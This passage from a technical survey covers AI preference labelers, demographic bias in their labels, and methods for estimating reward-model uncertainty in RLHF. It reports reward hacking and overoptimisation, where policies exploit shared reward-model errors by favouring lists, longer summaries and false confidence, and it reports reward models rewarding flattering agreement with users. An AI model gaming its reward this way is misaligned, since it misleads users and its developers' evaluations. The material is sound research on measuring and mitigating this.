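An AI labeler can also choose the right response with far too much confidence, so Bai and colleagues had to clamp the labels that followed written reasoning in Constitutional AI. Without the clamp, a label of 99% trains the reward model towards a gap of 4.6 between the two responses' scores. Clamping prevents such extreme gaps but gives a clear win and a narrow one the same label.

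In a later study by Mikhailov and colleagues, AI labelers called ties far less often than human annotators, who called them on 72% of comparisons of truthfulness and 95% of comparisons of safety. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five best AI labelers agreed with each other but not with the annotator, and in most of those cases the annotator had called a tie. A reward model trained on the AI labels would learn preferences between responses that people judge equal.

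Asking an AI labeler for its reasons does not reliably fix this. Written reasons slightly raised agreement with people when the labeler judged all the criteria at once, but lowered it when the labeler judged each one separately. Written reasons are also a poor way to catch mistakes, because labelers usually argued for the wrong verdict they had chosen. When people read the reasons given for wrong verdicts, they could tell which verdict the labeler had chosen 87% of the time, and thought the reasons supported the correct verdict only 2% of the time.

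### Whose preferences do AI labels reproduce?

When people disagree, an AI labeler may match some groups better than others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models on 7,210 English texts that people had rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. They compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with each demographic group's ratings. Most models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and all of them matched college-educated annotators best. The models matched men and women almost equally well.

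For models trained to follow instructions, the match with White annotators and the match with Black annotators differed by an average of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one step on the five-point scale. An earlier study, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), found no general tendency to agree with one group. Different models usually agreed more with the same group within a dataset, but the group varied between datasets. The default difference may therefore depend on the task and the annotators, so developers have to measure it for their own data.

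Asking the instruction-tuned models to answer as a person described in the prompt made almost no difference, on average, to how well their ratings matched those of annotators. It improved the match for White annotators and men but worsened it for Black and Asian annotators and women. The match worsened most for ratings of offensiveness. Black annotators rated texts 0.05 higher than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but describing the annotator as Black raised the models' ratings by 0.08. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet describing the annotator as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.04. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the models were responding to stereotypes.

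Giving a model more demographic detail about an annotator does not reliably improve its agreement with that annotator. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the recorded attributes with five small open models. Agreement with individual annotators was usually highest with one to three attributes and fell when the prompt included them all. The right attributes improved agreement on toxicity for four of the five models, but four did best on politeness with none, and adding race reduced Llama's agreement on politeness from 0.35 to 0.25.

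The results may be mixed partly because some of these tests involve a harder task than others. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that estimating a group's average judgement is much easier than reproducing how its members vary. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographic details are of little help in predicting a new individual's judgements. All these studies used ratings of single texts, so the effects could differ for comparisons between two responses.

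Another approach is to combine AI labelers that judge by different criteria. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) gives each labeler its own rubric and trains a small model to predict an overall preference from their scores. One version learns a separate curve for each labeler's score and adds the results, which shows how much each criterion matters. The combined model's R², the share of variation in preferences it explained, was 15% higher than that of a simple average of the scores. But the preferences came from personas played by a language model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover different weightings of known criteria but doesn't show whether those weightings match real people's.

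AI labels can also hide disagreement. If 70% of people prefer A and an AI labeler always picks A, its labels will look unanimous. Using several AI labelers recovers some of the disagreement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of AI labelers disagreed on the safety labels for 10% to 20% of texts, though the paper cites earlier findings that people disagree more. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with each other much more on texts that also divided people.

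Disagreement between models can therefore help developers choose which pairs to send to human annotators, but it is a less reliable guide to how many people hold each view. Research summarised in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that the spread of AI labels only partly matched human disagreement and differed between models.

### Human labels are biased too

Whether human labels have low bias depends on what they are meant to capture. They are unbiased by definition if the aim is to predict what these annotators would choose, but they can be wrong in consistent ways if the aim is to find the response the annotators would choose after checking the facts and thinking carefully.

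Length is the clearest example. People chose the longer response 60.2% of the time in Mikhailov and colleagues' data, 10 points above an even split, and the AI labelers chose it less than 5 points more often than people did. Some of the human preference is probably justified, because longer responses can contain more useful information. But *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that length is a dominant style influence on public votes on AI responses. Calibrating an AI labeler to match people would preserve whatever part of the preference is a mistake.

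Response order may influence people too. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators chose the response labelled A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgements on every criterion except safety. This might be position bias, or stronger models might have supplied response A more often.

The evidence on confidence and agreement with the user is less direct, because it comes mainly from reward models. The Anthropic reward model described earlier, trained on crowdworkers' choices, sometimes scored a well-written but false answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists overconfidence and flattering agreement among the known biases of reward models. Annotators who cannot check an answer may well reward a confident tone, and people may like to hear that they are right.

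These habits can also arise without preference labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which fine-tuning five models on warmer conversations, without preference labels, made them about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs.

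## Estimating how uncertain a learned reward is

A reward model scores any text, including text unlike anything its annotators saw, and the score does not show how much evidence supports it. Suppose 1,000 people compare two letters of condolence and split 500 to 500. A reward model trained on their labels gives the letters equal scores and predicts a 50% chance that the next person will prefer the first letter. The same model scores two proofs in a field of mathematics that its training data did not cover. By chance these scores are also equal, so it predicts 50% again.

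The uncertainty about the letters is aleatoric, meaning the labels themselves vary and more labels of the same kind would not remove the variation. The uncertainty about the proofs is epistemic. It comes from having too little data, so more data would reduce it. For example, a hundred mathematicians judging the proofs might all prefer the same one.

The reward gap is 0 in both cases, but they differ in how far that estimate could be from the truth. By the earlier formula, 1,000 evenly split labels give the gap a standard error of 0.06, which puts the true preference rate between 47% and 53%. For the proofs, a gap anywhere from −4 to 4 might be plausible, which corresponds to a preference rate between 2% and 98%. A large gap can be just as unreliable, since a model can accidentally score one unfamiliar response 3 points above another. *RewardUQ* notes that some studies nevertheless use the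 gap as their measure of uncertainty.

To separate the two kinds, imagine all the reward models that fit the labels about equally well, each with its own prediction p that A will win. The variance of the next label is then a sum of two parts:

total variance = variance of p across the models + average of p(1 − p)

The variance of p is the epistemic part, and the average of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part. For the letters, every plausible model predicts close to 50%, and the epistemic part is 0.00025 and the aleatoric part 0.24975. For the proofs, suppose half the plausible models predict 90% and the other half 10%. The epistemic part is then 0.16 and the aleatoric part 0.09. The two parts sum to 0.25 in both cases. The same calculation can also use entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 bit for a fair coin. The epistemic part is then the entropy of the average prediction minus the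 average entropy of the individual predictions. This is 0.53 bits for the proofs and less than 0.001 for the letters. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) applies the entropy version to each word that a language model writes.

Whether variation in labels counts as aleatoric depends on what information the data include. If religious annotators all preferred one letter and secular annotators all preferred the other, a model given each annotator's beliefs could predict every label, and none of the variation would be aleatoric, even with no additional comparisons.

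### Ensembles

Nobody can list every reward model that fits the labels, so practical methods use a sample of them or an approximation. To get a sample, called an ensemble, developers train K reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and sometimes give each one a different random selection of the data. They use the average score as the reward and the standard deviation of the scores as its uncertainty. If five models score a response 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 0.3 and 1.9, the reward is 1.7 and the uncertainty is 0.8. The models agree on familiar text because they were fitted to the same labels, but their scores diverge on unfamiliar text because the labels don't constrain them there.

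This measure can mislead because preference labels determine only the differences between scores, leaving each model free to settle on its own overall level. Suppose three models score responses A and B as 1.5 and 0.6, 1.2 and 0.3, and 0.9 and 0.0. All three score A 0.9 higher than B, yet the standard deviation of each response's score is 0.3. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in every pair, which pulls the centre of each model's scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and notes that developers often overlook it.

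K complete reward models take K times as much compute as one, both to train and to score responses during reinforcement learning. Two designs need less compute because the models share most of the network.

One method keeps a single language model frozen and trains K small networks, called heads, on its features. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads with two layers of 128 units. With 4,096 features, each head has about half a million parameters, and all 20 have about 11 million, far fewer than the billions in a language model. The language model runs only once per response, regardless of the number of heads. An added penalty keeps each head close to its random starting point, so the heads still differ where the labels do little to constrain them. This ensemble can show uncertainty about how to weigh the features but not about whether they are the right features. If the frozen model represents a sound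 proof and a flawed one identically, each head will give both proofs the same score.

The other design changes the features too. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W_k = W + B_k A_k

Each member k of the ensemble has its own A_k and B_k. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 adds 131,072 numbers to the original 16.8 million, less than 1%. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which such ensembles kept much of the accuracy and calibration of full ensembles while using a fraction of the resources. The savings are mainly in training and memory. Scoring a response still takes K passes through the network, because each adapter changes the computation inside it.

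### Dropout

Monte Carlo dropout gets many predictions from one trained model. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and score the same response K times, with different units switched off each time. *When to ASK* (2026) describes the variance across these passes as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty and their average entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

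The method needs no extra models, but it suits only networks trained with dropout, in which some units are randomly removed. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that this limits its use on pretrained models. *RewardUQ* therefore fine-tunes a policy by DPO with dropout just before the final layer. It then computes the reward from the policy's probabilities 20 times, each with a new random selection of units removed.

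The size of the resulting uncertainty also depends on a setting that developers choose. Take a linear reward with weights wᵢ and features zᵢ. If each feature drops out with probability q, and the program scales up the remaining ones to compensate, the standard deviation of the score is

√( q / (1 − q) × Σ (wᵢ zᵢ)² )

This formula does not include the number of labels, which can matter only through its effect on the trained weights. If the weights stay the same, raising q from 1% to 10%, the range that *RewardUQ* searched, more than triples the standard deviation. The standard deviation can still rank responses by uncertainty, but its absolute size means little until someone checks it against held-out labels.

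### The Laplace approximation

For a reward model whose last step is a weighted sum of features, r = θᵀz, a formula can replace the ensemble. The weights θ start with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Developers find the weights that best fit both the prior and the labels, then measure how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from that best point. The Laplace approximation treats the plausible weights as a bell curve around it, narrow where the fit worsens quickly and wide where it hardly changes. The curvature is

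H = Σ p(1 − p) × v vᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training pairs, v is the difference between the two responses' features, p is the predicted preference probability, I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of the prior. The uncertainty of the score for a response with features z is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

In the earlier example, 990 labelled pairs differed in correctness and only 10 in flattery. With λ = 1, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.07 for the weight on correctness and 0.53 for the weight on flattery. A response with five units of flattery therefore has an uncertainty of 2.7, which shows that the 3.2 points it gained by accident are unreliable.

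Each pair's contribution to H is called its Fisher information. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that a comparison is most informative when the two responses' features differ greatly and the outcome is hard to predict. They also warn that intervals built this way need care in RLHF, because developers often choose new comparisons based on earlier ones and annotators differ.

The method takes little compute because it needs only one matrix, with a row and a column for each feature. Covering every parameter of a language model would take a matrix with billions of rows, so developers apply the method to the final layer or an adapter. With a linear head, the formula treats the features as known, so it misses uncertainty about the features themselves, as an ensemble of heads does. *RewardUQ* also leaves out the factor p(1 − p) to update H one pair at a time. That factor is at most 0.25, so wherever the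 labels outweigh the prior, leaving it out cuts the calculated uncertainty to half or less.

### Models that output a mean and a variance

Another family of reward models outputs two numbers for each response, a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. These models assume that each time someone judges a pair, a reward for each response is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the two draws into a choice. The extra noise moves the predicted probabilities towards 50%. If response A's mean reward is 2 higher than response B's, the predicted probability that A wins is 88% when s is 0 for both responses and about 73% when s is 2 for both.

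That is also the win rate for a gap of 1 without noise, so we cannot tell from labels on this pair which description is right. We can tell only from patterns across many pairs, and only if the model's assumptions hold. The standard deviation mainly captures variation in the labels, such as annotators' disagreement over religious condolences. *RewardUQ* includes Siththaranjan and colleagues' method for hidden context in this family of models. It does not test the family, on the grounds that the Bradley–Terry model already treats each label as a weighted coin toss and needs no second source of randomness.

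The standard deviation s is no more reliable than the mean r on unfamiliar text, because the network learned both from the same labels. The same errors that lead it to give the two proofs a high r can also lead it to give them a small s.

### Intervals checked on held-out ratings

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model on ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. The model predicts several quantiles of the rating a response will receive, such as the values that 10%, 50% and 90% of ratings should fall below, and the median serves as the reward. The researchers then use held-out ratings to find how wide a band of quantiles must be to contain 90% of them. A theorem guarantees that bands set this way will contain at least 90% of new ratings on average, even if the model's quantiles are poor, as long as the new responses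 come from the same source as the held-out ones.

The researchers compared their method with more than a dozen others. They used each method to rank test responses by uncertainty, then measured how well the reward predicted the ratings of the least uncertain half. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those ratings that the predictions explained.

| How the half was chosen | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
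|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Held-out quantile intervals | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

Dropout and ensembles look better when measured by average squared error, but for dropout on HelpSteer, much of the improvement came from selecting responses whose ratings were close together and therefore easy to predict. The error fell from 0.61 to 0.44 in the half of the responses selected using dropout, but the true ratings in that half also varied about a quarter less. R² accounts for this smaller variation, and by that measure selecting with dropout was hardly better than selecting at random.

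The width of these intervals mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, since ratings can be hard to predict because people disagree or because the model has too little training data. Developers most need the intervals when responses shift severely during reinforcement learning, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals may be unreliable then, despite the guarantee.

### How RewardUQ compares the methods

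Most studies of reward uncertainty use one method and judge it by the policy it helps to train. *RewardUQ*, which a team at ETH Zurich released in February 2026, instead tests four of the methods directly: 20 small heads, 8 low-rank adapters, dropout, and the Laplace approximation for a linear head. Each method supplies a reward r and an uncertainty u for every response, from which the researchers form two bounds:

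upper reward = r + β × u

lower reward = r − β × u

Here β has nothing to do with the KL penalty. It sets the width of the interval and was 2 for the heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Laplace approximation, so equal values of u do not mean equal confidence across methods. The bounds on the probability that people prefer A to B pair one response's best case with the other's worst:

upper probability = σ(upper reward of A − lower reward of B)

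lower probability = σ(lower reward of A − upper reward of B)

Suppose A has a reward of 1.2 and an uncertainty of 0.3, and B has a reward of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.25. The gap is 0.9, so the model gives A a 71% chance of being preferred. With β = 2, A's reward lies between 0.6 and 1.8 and B's between −0.2 and 0.8, so the gap lies between −0.2 and 2.0 and the probability between 45% and 88%. *RewardUQ* classifies this prediction as unconfident because the two reward intervals overlap, which happens exactly when the range of probabilities includes 50%. If both uncertainties were half as large, the probability would lie between 59% and 81%, the intervals would no longer overlap, and the prediction would be confident.

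Comparing each prediction with the annotator's choice gives four outcomes. A prediction can be confident and true, confident and false, unconfident and true, or unconfident and false. A good model has many confident true predictions and few confident false ones. To rank models by a single number, the researchers use

score = CT / (acc + 0.2 × (1 − acc)) − CF / ((1 − acc) + 0.2 × acc)

where acc is pairwise accuracy and CT and CF are the shares of all pairs with confident true and confident false predictions. Take a model with 80% accuracy that is confidently right on 50% of pairs and confidently wrong on 5%. Its score is 0.5/0.84 − 0.05/0.36 = 0.46. At this accuracy, one confident mistake costs as much as 2.3 confident successes gain.

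Because the score also rewards accuracy, it can favor a model whose uncertainty estimates are useless. A model with 85% accuracy and zero-width intervals is fully confident even when it is wrong, yet it scores 0.50 and ranks above the more careful model.

A separate measure, the expected bound calibration error, checks whether the bounds hold. The researchers sort pairs into bins by their lower probability and compute

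bound error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × max(lower_b − freq_b, 0)

where n_b is the number of pairs in bin b, lower_b is their average lower bound and freq_b is how often people actually preferred the response in question. A bin with an average lower bound of 60% adds an error of 5 points, weighted by its size, if people preferred the response 55% of the time, and nothing if they preferred it 75% of the time. The test includes each pair in both orders, so the upper bounds give the same result. Very wide intervals pass easily. A model that says "between 0% and 100%" every time has no bound error, which is why this measure makes sense only alongside the share of confident predictions.

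The team trained the models on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback with about 62,000 pairs, a Skywork dataset with 77,000 and the dataset for the Tulu 3 model with 273,000. Some models started from Qwen 3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork-Reward-V2, versions of Qwen 3 with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout take more resources to train, so the team tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. It chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback, keeping only those with a calibration error below 5 points and a bound error below 1 point. It then tested the resulting models on RewardBench.

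The Laplace approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored below the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. Model size and the starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen gained the most from starting with Skywork. When they started from plain Qwen 3, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the features. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, because confident mistakes fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose.

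*RewardUQ* reports that the ordinary calibration error stayed below 10 points and the bound error below 4 in all configurations. Small models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident in their other predictions. The ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had unusually unreliable bounds, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

Starting from Skywork gives better results partly because the model is more accurate, which raises the ranking score. Skywork was also trained on 26 million pairs, roughly 100 to 400 times as many as the researchers added, so the comparison repeats, for uncertainty, the earlier finding that a better starting model can help more than a better dataset. For someone with few labels, starting from an existing reward model matters more than which uncertainty method is added to it. However, the Laplace formula counts only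 the newly added pairs and treats the model's features as fixed, so its uncertainty estimate leaves out any errors that Skywork's original training built into those features.

### When all the models make the same mistake

Every method in *RewardUQ* builds its interval around one pretrained model, and the intervals are tested on RewardBench's fixed set of responses. The results therefore don't show what happens when a policy moves away from the training data and the ensemble members are all wrong in the same way.

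In a 2023 study, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained a T5 language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses to a prompt, they chose different ones more than half the time.

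Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models shared more errors when they came from the same pretraining run. They had one reward model choose the best of several responses, then had the others score its choice. Models from the same pretraining run scored it higher than models from different runs did, at every size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed will therefore tend to agree on an overrated response, and the low spread in its scores will look like evidence that the reward is accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues also mention an earlier negative result by Gleave and Irving, who suspected in 2022 that their ensemble had failed because its members shared a pretrained model.

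Varying the pretraining helped but did not solve the problem. Even an ensemble with five pretraining runs overvalued five features. In the helpfulness preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but policies trained against the ensemble, or against three of its five members, wrote lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the members rewarded these features, so the problem could not be detected from disagreement among them.

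The members of an ensemble can agree closely even on responses far from the training data. Suppose annotators compared summaries that differed by at most one sentence and slightly preferred the longer ones. Every member of the ensemble learns that a sentence adds about 0.5 points, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05. For a summary ten sentences longer than the rest, they predict 5 extra points with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both figures are ten times larger, so an interval of two standard deviations runs from 4 to 6 points, yet readers may hate the long summary. The ensemble's spread reflects uncertainty about how much each sentence adds, but not about whether the reward keeps rising linearly with length. Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same weakness in dropout and other methods that do not measure how far a response lies from the training data.

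The Laplace approximation does account for that distance, but only along the features the reward model uses. It detected the flattery error because few labelled pairs differed in flattery. It would miss the length error because many pairs differed in length, and all of them linked length to preference in the same direction.

Later work traced some shared errors to the pretrained model itself. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. The original language models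 showed the same difference before preference training.

To rule out differences in the labels as the cause, the researchers trained Gemma and Llama reward models on identical data. With 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the models shrank early in training and then levelled off. With another dataset, the difference became small after about 100,000 pairs, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. Developers with a few thousand human labels should therefore expect much of what their reward model scores highly to depend on its pretraining. Ten Gemma-based reward models could agree closely in scoring "love" above "freedom" without any annotator having expressed that preference. The test used one-word answers, so it does not measure how much such differences matter in ordinary responses.

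Mixing model families removes this error but not errors that the families share. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models built on Llama, Qwen and the older DeBERTa. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an admission of doubt. Adding such an admission to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. An ensemble of all five would reward false confidence, with little disagreement among its members.

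### How much agreement is worth

How far shared errors mislead an ensemble depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If K members have equally large errors and every two of them have a correlation of ρ, then for the purpose of averaging they are worth

K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent members. Let s be the typical error of one member. The members' scores then differ from one another by about s × √(1 − ρ), because an error that they all share cancels when we compare them. The error of their average is s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). For ten members:

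| Correlation of errors | Worth in independent members | Measured spread | Actual error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.89 s | 0.53 s |
| 0.56 | 1.7 | 0.66 s | 0.78 s |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.22 s | 0.98 s |

At a correlation of 0.2, the spread is larger than the error. At 0.95, the error is over four times the spread, and adding members would hardly help.

These three correlations come from studies of AI judges, which give right or wrong verdicts instead of scores, so they are only a guide to reward models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 for a panel of ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompts each. The correlation was 0.56 for three of the strongest judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often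 as independent judges would, and the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The highest value, 0.94 to 0.97, comes from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which collected repeated votes from one Qwen 3 model. Another model's repeated votes had a correlation of about 0.7.

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models from different companies were as strongly correlated as those of three Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak judges made the panel's errors more independent, since the correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07. Adding five open models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel was less accurate than the three strongest judges alone, with a majority vote that was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3%.

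Unanimity among AI judges is weaker evidence than it looks because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges gave the wrong answer on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Treating correlated votes as independent can also overstate statistical significance. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 preference pairs and tested whether the ten judges preferred one set of responses. In one category, counting all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted as one observation.

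### Confidence about the wrong preferences

Labels can create shared errors as well, and no variety among the models will remove those. When the labels come from an AI, all these methods estimate uncertainty about the AI labeler's preferences instead of people's. The learned reward's distance from human preferences has two parts:

learned gap − human gap = (learned gap − AI labeler's gap) + (AI labeler's gap − human gap)

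More AI labels shrink the first part, and the spread of an ensemble or the width of a Laplace interval reflects only that part. In the earlier example of a labeler biased towards length, ten reward models trained on 1,000 of its labels would all put the longer response ahead by about 0.2, although people slightly prefer the shorter one. This would happen even if each started from a different pretrained model and used a different seed.

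GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback. When Pan and colleagues' method selects the half of the dataset on which it is most certain, it selects the responses whose GPT-4 ratings it can best predict. People might rate those responses quite differently. *RewardUQ* also chose its methods' settings on UltraFeedback, so it tuned their confidence to GPT-4's judgements. To estimate how far an AI's judgements differ from people's, developers need human labels on at least some of the pairs that the AI has labelled.

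## Does knowing the uncertainty help?

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it changes a decision. Developers can use one to lower the reward for responses whose scores are uncertain, to choose which pairs people should label, or to decide when to accept an AI labeler's label. The evidence is strongest for the last use, because developers check those estimates against human labels.

### Acting on the lower bound

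Pessimism means acting on a lower bound for the reward instead of its best estimate:

pessimistic reward = r − k × u

Here r is the response's score, u is its uncertainty and k sets how cautious the rule is. Suppose one response scores 2.0 ± 1.5 and another scores 1.5 ± 0.3. Ranking by score alone puts the first ahead. With k = 1, the first falls to 0.5 and the second only to 1.2, so the second ranks higher, as it does at any k above 0.42.

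If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the first response is better 63% of the time, so this can look like a mistake. But adding candidates strengthens the case for pessimism and calls for a larger k. Suppose the policy also writes 100 responses whose true reward is 0 and whose scores have a typical error of 1.5. The highest of those 100 scores will be about 3.8 on average, so best-of-N sampling will usually return one of them. With k = 1, that response still beats the reliable one, 2.3 to 1.2. With k = 2.5, it falls to about 0 and the reliable one to 0.75.

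Liu, Lu and Sun study pessimistic best-of-N, which returns the candidate with the highest lower bound. They prove that, under their linear model, its expected loss compared with picking the truly best candidate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. The loss depends on how well the labels cover the best responses, not everything the policy might write.

Subtracting the same amount from the score of every response to a prompt would change nothing, so pessimism helps only if u tends to be larger for the responses that the reward model overrates.

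With an ensemble, the most cautious rule is to use the lowest score. The five scores in the earlier example (2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 0.3 and 1.9) average 1.7, but this worst-case rule gives the response 0.3. A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average, which gives 1.4 with a multiplier of 0.5. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that both rules and the plain average are limits or approximations of a single formula:

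pessimistic reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

The average is over the plausible rewards for the response, and β is the KL penalty. The result approaches the plain average when β is very large and the lowest plausible reward when β is near zero. If the plausible rewards follow a bell curve, the formula becomes r − u²/(2β). In the example with two responses, the reliable one scores higher when β = 1 (1.5 to 0.9), but the uncertain one scores higher when β = 3 (1.6 to 1.5). A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point, so the penalty for uncertain rewards should be larger.

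### What ensembles achieved

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested these rules with simulated annotators. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The researchers then trained five much smaller reward models on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds. In half the experiments, they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

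In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three ways of combining the scores beat the average single reward model, improving the gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the scores led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the two pessimistic rules did not lead to any.

With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce the policy's final quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered that quality. With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble's scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their average. It grew by only about 20% when the reward included a penalty for variance, which kept the policy away from responses on which the reward models disagreed.

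This experiment suited ensembles because the added label errors were random, so there was no consistent error for all five models to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences in the same year and got weaker results. They compared single reward models with two kinds of five-member ensemble, using a larger reward model as the judge. In best-of-N tests on summaries, those chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90% for those that also varied the pretraining run.

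During reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles from different pretraining runs. Scores from PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the same preference data, showed more overoptimisation than the larger model's scores did. Ensembles could not prevent habits that all their members rewarded, such as writing longer summaries.

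Eisenstein and colleagues also found that a plain average of the models' scores usually did about as well as any other way of combining them. Subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly when small reward models judged summaries, and using the lowest score was generally worse. Much of the benefit of an ensemble therefore seems to come from averaging, which does not require an uncertainty estimate. Pessimistic rules improved more on the average in Coste and colleagues' tests, where random label noise made disagreement between the models a better sign of error.

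Designs that use less compute may work about as well. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), PPO reached about the same gold score with one three-headed reward model as with three separate reward models.

### Newer tests on language models

Liu, Lu and Sun tested pessimistic best-of-N on 805 prompts with up to 128 responses each, and added the same lower bound to three other versions of best-of-N. An existing 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the chosen responses. The pessimistic version did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the gains were small. For ordinary best-of-N, pessimism added between 2 and 6 points, while increasing the number of candidates from 40 to 128 lowered the score by about 50 points with or without pessimism. A version that favoured responses close to what the policy usually writes scored about 100 points higher than ordinary best-of-N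 with 128 candidates, even without the lower bound.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) bases a method on that preference for typical responses. A small network is trained, without preference labels, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the policy's ordinary responses to school mathematics problems. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar kinds of response, and the method subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, first at the best number of candidates and then at 512.

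| Test | Reward model only | Typicality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| Varied reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The method largely prevented the decline on school mathematics. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response worked best, so the reward model's scores made the choice of response worse. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model favoured a long, wrong answer that was not in the required format, and the penalty moved a short, correctly formatted answer to first place. Such a penalty might help less with open-ended writing, which has no standard format.

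Other recent methods make similar adjustments. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose features lie far from those of the starting policy's responses, and derives the penalty from the worst case over plausible reward weights. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), Duan, Rong and colleagues build the reward from a few hidden factors with uncertain values, to keep length and style from dominating it. They report much less overoptimisation.

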